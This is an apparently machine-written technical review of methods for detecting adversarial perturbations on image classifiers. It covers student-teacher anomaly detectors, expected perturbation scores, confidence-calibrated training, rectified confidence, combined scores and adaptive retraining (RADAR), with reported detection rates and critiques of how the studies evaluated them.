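Researchers have built detectors whose scores rise under oblivious attacks with perturbation budgets as small as 1/255. There is much weaker evidence that scores still rise this early under adaptive attacks.

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) lists three requirements for a good detector. Detection should improve steadily as ε grows. It should begin at perturbations too small to fool the classifier. No perturbation of a practical size should both fool the classifier and pass the detector. The first requirement can be met only against oblivious attacks, because the best attack never does worse with a larger budget. Against an adaptive attacker, only the third requirement matters.

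### Networks that copy the classifier's features

Rojas adapts a method from factory inspection, where a system learns what undamaged products look like. A "teacher" network, of the same design as the classifier under attack, turns each image into features. Ten smaller "student" networks learn to reproduce those features from clean images, seeing only a small patch at a time (17 by 17 pixels on CIFAR-10). An attack should push the teacher's features somewhere the students have not learned to follow. For M students with outputs sₙ and average output s̄, and a teacher with output t, the detector computes

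e = (1/M) Σₙ ‖sₙ − t‖² and v = (1/M) Σₙ ‖sₙ − s̄‖²

Here e is the copying error and v is the disagreement among the students. The detector puts both on a common scale using each one's mean and standard deviation on clean images, then adds them.

A student that copied the teacher perfectly on attacked images would give a flat score. Detection also suffers if the student copies the teacher badly on clean images, because its error is then high on all images, which forces τ up, and the score passes τ only at a larger perturbation. This poor copying probably explains the results on varied photographs. Under FGSM, the mean score passed the thresholds for 1% and 10% false positives at very small perturbations on MNIST, but only between 8/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

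The table gives results for oblivious PGD attacks. Each detection figure is an average over all false positive rates from 0% to 20%, calculated from the partial areas under the curve that Rojas reports. Random guessing would give 10%. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how much features normally vary in each direction. ACGAN is described below.

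| Budget ε | CIFAR-10: classifier accuracy | CIFAR-10: students | CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10: ACGAN | ImageNet: students | ImageNet: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 5.0% | 23% | 48% | 77% | 11% | 67% |
| 8/255 | 0.4% | 44% | 84% | 78% | 12% | 77% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 84% | 99% | 70% | 15% | 88% |
| 32/255 | 0.0% | 99% | 100% | 60% | 34% | 95% |
| 64/255 | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 55% | 89% | 99% |

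On ImageNet, PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero at 4/255, but the students detected it little better than chance at strengths up to 16/255. Their curve looks much better against FGSM, with an average detection rate of 62% at 16/255, compared with 15% against PGD. The Mahalanobis detector did better than the students on both datasets, but it was trained on FGSM attacks, while the students were trained only on clean images.

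On SVHN, FGSM at a perturbation strength of 4/255 cut accuracy from 95.9% to 52.3%, while the average detection rate was 63%. These figures from Rojas's thesis don't support its description of SVHN as a dataset where the score rises well before the classifier fails.

### Averaging a density gradient over noisy copies

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, got a much earlier rise from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Such a model estimates the gradient ∇ log p(x), which points from an image towards more typical ones. An attacked image tends to have a longer gradient than a clean one, but at any single noise level the lengths overlap heavily. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the gradient over many noise levels t:

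S(x) = Eₜ[∇ log pₜ(x)]

where pₜ is the density of clean images after noise of level t. Their detector, EPS-AD, compares S(x) with the same vector for n clean images. It uses a kernel k, which is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for very different ones. Apart from terms that are the same for every image, the score is

−(2/n) Σᵢ k(S(xᵢ), S(x))

The table gives AUCs on ImageNet for EPS-AD, two simpler versions and LID.

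| Score | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient at one noise level | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Length of the averaged gradient | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| EPS-AD | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LID | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Averaging accounts for most of the gain at 4/255 but little of it at 1/255, where the comparison with clean images matters more. That comparison uses a kernel trained on 10,000 clean images and 20,000 FGSM attacks at 1/255. EPS-AD therefore benefits from training at the smallest budget, and Metzen and colleagues also found that such training carries over well to larger budgets. But the kernel isn't enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to raw images instead of S(x), the AUC against PGD was 0.71 at both 2/255 and 4/255.

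Zhang and colleagues report no false positive rate. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, their AUCs at 1/255 correspond to detecting about 81% of PGD attacks and 97% of AutoAttack attacks at a 5% false positive rate. In Lorenz and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack fooled an ImageNet classifier almost every time at this budget, so a defender willing to let 10% of attacks succeed undetected would need to catch about 90% of them.

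For normally distributed data, Zhang and colleagues prove that a perturbation δ shifts the mean of S by

−Eₜ[δ / (γₜ²σ² + σₜ²)]

where σ² is the variance of the data, γₜ the factor by which the noising process shrinks the image, and σₜ² the variance of the added noise. The shift is proportional to δ, so the score should respond from the start. But the proof treats δ as the same for every image. An attacker who sees the data first can sometimes preserve the clean distribution exactly, as in Smirnov's model, and then no score can rise.

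The detector's AUC also depends on the number of noise levels. On CIFAR-10, against an ℓ2 version of FGSM, it was 0.70 with 5 levels, 0.9995 with 20 and 0.987 with 1,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline from 20 to 1,000 levels to heavy noise hiding the difference between clean and attacked images. With the best settings, the detector took 0.04 seconds per CIFAR-10 image but 2.4 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card.

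In an adaptive test on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, PGD maximised the classifier's loss minus α times the detector score. The detector's AUC fell from 1.00 at α = 0 to 0.935 at α = 0.00001 and 0.915 at α = 1. The share of attacks that fooled the classifier fell from 96% at α = 0 to 4% at α = 1, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detector is robust. But the AUC at α = 1 is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack rarely fools the classifier there. They don't report the share for any α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.00001, an AUC of 0.935 implies that about 31% of attacks escape detection at a 5% false positive rate, and many of those may have fooled the classifier.

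### Giving the score more time to rise

A more robust classifier fails at a larger perturbation, but this helps detection only if the score still works on attacks against that classifier. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Zhang and colleagues at 2/255, LID's AUC against PGD was 0.88 for an undefended network and 0.75 for an adversarially trained one, while a kernel density score's fell from 0.89 to 0.57. EPS-AD stayed above 0.99 for both networks because it models clean images and doesn't use the classifier's features.

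The comparison somewhat overstates how weak the feature-based scores are. Those detectors are trained on attacks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks that rarely fool a robust network make poor training examples. Still, EPS-AD and an adversarially trained classifier look promising together, and an adaptive attack on both would be a better test than the attack on EPS-AD alone.

### Training confidence to fall with the perturbation

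*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT, 2019) trains the classifier on labels that become less certain as the perturbation grows. In a simple version with ten classes, the label for a frog would go from 100% "frog" on the clean image to 55% "frog" and 5% for each other class at half the training budget, then to 10% for every class at the full budget. If the network learned this perfectly, its confidence would fall steadily as ε grows, so one minus the confidence would be a detector score that rises steadily.

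*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested CCAT on CIFAR-10 and proposed another measure, rectified confidence, which the next part explains. The table gives accuracy on accepted images under oblivious PGD attacks, with thresholds that reject at most 5% of correctly classified images.

| Training method | Rejection measure | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
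|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | confidence | 86.5% | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Basic adversarial training | rectified confidence | 86.9% | 58.2% | 35.3% |
| CCAT | confidence | 92.4% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| CCAT | rectified confidence | 94.1% | 53.9% | 48.0% |

CCAT starts lower at 8/255 but loses much less when the budget doubles. Its confidence also becomes better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUC rising from 0.64 to 0.68, while under basic adversarial training AUC falls from 0.77 to 0.69.

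The result depends heavily on the attack. At 8/255, CCAT's accuracy on accepted images dropped from 51.7% to 34.2% under an attack that tries several wrong classes in turn, although this attack also ignored the rejection rule. Basic adversarial training with rectified confidence still had 56.2%. Pang and colleagues suggest that CCAT calibrates the probability of the true class, whereas the system rejects images based on the highest probability of any class. These probabilities differ whenever the classifier is wrong. CCAT had the opposite problem on MNIST, where its score rose so early that Chen and colleagues could make it reject almost every digit with a tiny, harmless change.

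### Coupling two rejection measures

Pang and colleagues try to reject wrong answers, whether or not an attack caused them. Let c be the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen class, and p the probability that it gives to the true class. When c is above ½, p equals c if the answer is right, and is at most 1 − c, which is below ½, if the answer is wrong. A system with access to p could therefore catch every mistake made with c above ½.

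A working system doesn't know the true class. Pang and colleagues add a second output to the classifier, A(x), and train it to estimate p/c. The rectified confidence is then

r = c · A(x)

Suppose A(x) is within ξ/2 of the correct ratio, and the system accepts an image only if c > 1/(2 − ξ). For a right answer the ratio is 1, so r is at least c(1 − ξ/2), which is above ½. For a wrong answer, r is at most

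p + cξ/2 ≤ 1 − c(1 − ξ/2) < ½

Rejecting any image with r below ½ then removes all the remaining mistakes. With ξ = 0.2, for example, the confidence must be above 0.56 and A(x) must be off by no more than 0.1.

The guarantee doesn't cover images on which A(x) is less accurate, and an attacker can search for those. Pang and colleagues argue that learning A(x) to within ξ = 0.1 is about as hard as a 20-class classification problem, and estimate that A(x) would be that accurate on 70% to 90% of CIFAR test images. For a guarantee against every perturbation within a budget, they cite the accuracy of certified classifiers, which is far lower.

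In practice, rectifying the confidence helped little. On PGD attacks against an adversarially trained network, accuracy on accepted images was 57.2% when rejecting on confidence and 58.4% when rejecting on rectified confidence. Rejecting on p itself would have given 88.8%, so rectification gained 1.2 points of a possible 31.6. These tests left out the accompanying confidence threshold, so they don't measure the coupled rule directly.

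Pang and colleagues also searched for the smallest perturbation that fools both parts of the system. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier alone took an ℓ∞ change of 15.0, apparently in pixel steps, while fooling it and also getting a high rectified confidence took 38.6. With energy-based detection, another rejection method, the figures were 14.7 and 37.5, so rectified confidence adds little here too. The search required a score better than that of half the training images, which is much harder than passing a threshold that rejects 5%, so an attacker could probably get past the real threshold with a smaller change.

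### Combining scores that fail at different strengths

In Rojas's CIFAR-10 results, ACGAN works best at small budgets and the students at large ones. ACGAN trains one network to generate images and another to distinguish them from real photographs and predict each image's class. An image is suspicious if the second network classifies it as generated or disagrees with the classifier about its class. Large perturbations fool the second network about the class as well, so detection falls as ε grows. Rojas didn't combine the two detectors, but a simple model shows what a defender might gain by doing so.

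Suppose the clean values of two scores, A and B, are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. An oblivious attack shifts A by 3 at a small ε, 1.5 at a medium ε and 0.5 at a large ε, and it shifts B by 0.5, 1.5 and 3 at the same three values. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of about 5%.

| Rule | Small ε | Middle ε | Large ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 91% | 44% | 13% |
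| B alone | 13% | 44% | 91% |
| Reject if either score is high | 86% | 54% | 86% |
| Add the scores | 80% | 68% | 80% |

Both combinations remove the worst failures. The either-or rule detects slightly fewer attacks at small and large ε, because each score gets only half of the allowed false positives and so needs a higher threshold. Adding the scores works better at middle values of ε, where neither score is clearly high but both have risen. An attacker who can choose ε will choose those values, so the sum is the safer rule here. MagNet was also weakest at middle values of κ.

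Tuna and colleagues' detector, which combines uncertainty with closeness, benefits from the same effect. But combining can also hurt. Training the LID detector on five values of κ made it worse at κ = 0. ACGAN does not always do well at small budgets either. On MNIST it did worse than guessing at 4/255, though attacks of that size rarely fooled the classifier.

### Evading all the scores at once

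The gain in the table assumes that the attacker ignores both scores. If an adaptive attacker can find an altered image within the budget that fools the classifier and keeps both scores below their thresholds, the combination offers no protection.

Adding scores makes this search harder, but perhaps not by much. Over small steps, the classifier's loss and the scores change almost linearly. The attacker can remove any part of the loss gradient that lies along the scores' gradients, then move in the remaining direction, which raises the loss while hardly changing the scores. Random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are almost perpendicular, so if the gradients were random, avoiding two scores would shorten the loss gradient by about 0.03%, and avoiding 100 would shorten it by 1.6%. Real gradients aren't random, and a useful score has a gradient that overlaps strongly with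 the loss gradient, so that raising the loss also raises the score.

Rojas tested each detector separately with PGD aimed at both the classifier and the detector, at ε = 0.1 and a 10% false positive rate. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack succeeded undetected on a large share of images against every detector. On SVHN, it succeeded about 20% of the time against the students and nearly always against the others. Combining the students with other detectors would presumably keep most of the students' protection on SVHN, but the other scores would add little.

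On MNIST the attack failed against all four detectors. This may have more to do with the classifier than with the detectors. The classifier's accuracy under ordinary PGD was still 96% at 16/255 and fell to 22% only at 32/255. An ε of 0.1 is about 25/255, between those two values. The attack also ran for only 20 steps, and Rojas accepts that more steps or random restarts might raise its success.

### Retraining the detector on attacks aimed at it

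Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, train a detector on adaptive attacks while leaving the classifier unchanged. Their method, RADAR, starts with a detector trained on ordinary PGD attacks at 16/255. It then attacks the classifier and the current detector together, trains the detector on the results, and repeats. This resembles the retraining by Metzen and colleagues but uses two stronger attacks, Orthogonal PGD and Selective PGD. Orthogonal PGD removes the conflicting part of the gradient, as described above. Selective PGD targets the classifier only while its answer is correct, and the detector only while it rejects the image.

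The table gives results at 16/255, averaged over six network designs. Undetected success is at a 5% false positive rate.

| Dataset | AUC, oblivious PGD, before | AUC, orthogonal PGD, before | Undetected success, orthogonal PGD, before | Undetected success, orthogonal PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 1.00 | 0.00 | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 98% | 0% |

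An AUC of 0.00 means the detectors scored every attacked image as cleaner than every clean image. The same detectors had been perfect against oblivious attacks, so those results did not reveal the weakness.

After retraining, the detector caught fewer attacks at smaller budgets. Undetected success reached up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for some networks and budgets, but stayed at zero on SVHN. The best attack's undetected success can't fall as the budget grows, so the attack at 16/255 must have missed adversarial images that an attack with a smaller budget found. Lapid and colleagues instead interpret the improvement at larger budgets as better detection.

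The step size may be one reason. Lapid and colleagues report a step size of 0.03, which is nearly half the budget of 16/255 and three times their smallest stated budget, 0.01. If they kept it for all budgets, the attack at 0.01 could do little more than jump between the extremes of its range. They also report that the attacker's loss levelled off at a high value after a few steps, and they take this as evidence of robustness, but a loss can also level off when the gradients are no longer useful for choosing the attack's direction.

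Tramèr's reduction gives another reason for doubt. One of the CIFAR-10 networks had 94.2% clean accuracy, and its retrained detector let no attacks through at 16/255 with 5% false positives. By the reduction, that implies a classifier with about 89% robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas in 2021 Pang and colleagues put the best robust accuracy at about 67%. Retraining clearly defeats the attacks used during retraining, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

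### How far each remedy has been tested

The table lists the smallest ℓ∞ budget in each set of tests. A blank cell means that the tests did not report it.

| Remedy | Smallest budget | False positive rate | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student ensemble | 1/255 (FGSM), 4/255 (PGD) | 1% and 10% | yes, at 25.5/255 |
| Expected perturbation score | 1/255 | | yes, at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 |
| CCAT, in the tests by Pang and colleagues | 8/255 | at most 5% of correctly classified images | |
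| Rectified confidence | 8/255 | at most 5% of correctly classified images | yes, at 8/255 and by smallest perturbation |
| RADAR | 2.6/255 | 5% | yes, from 2.6/255 to 16/255 |
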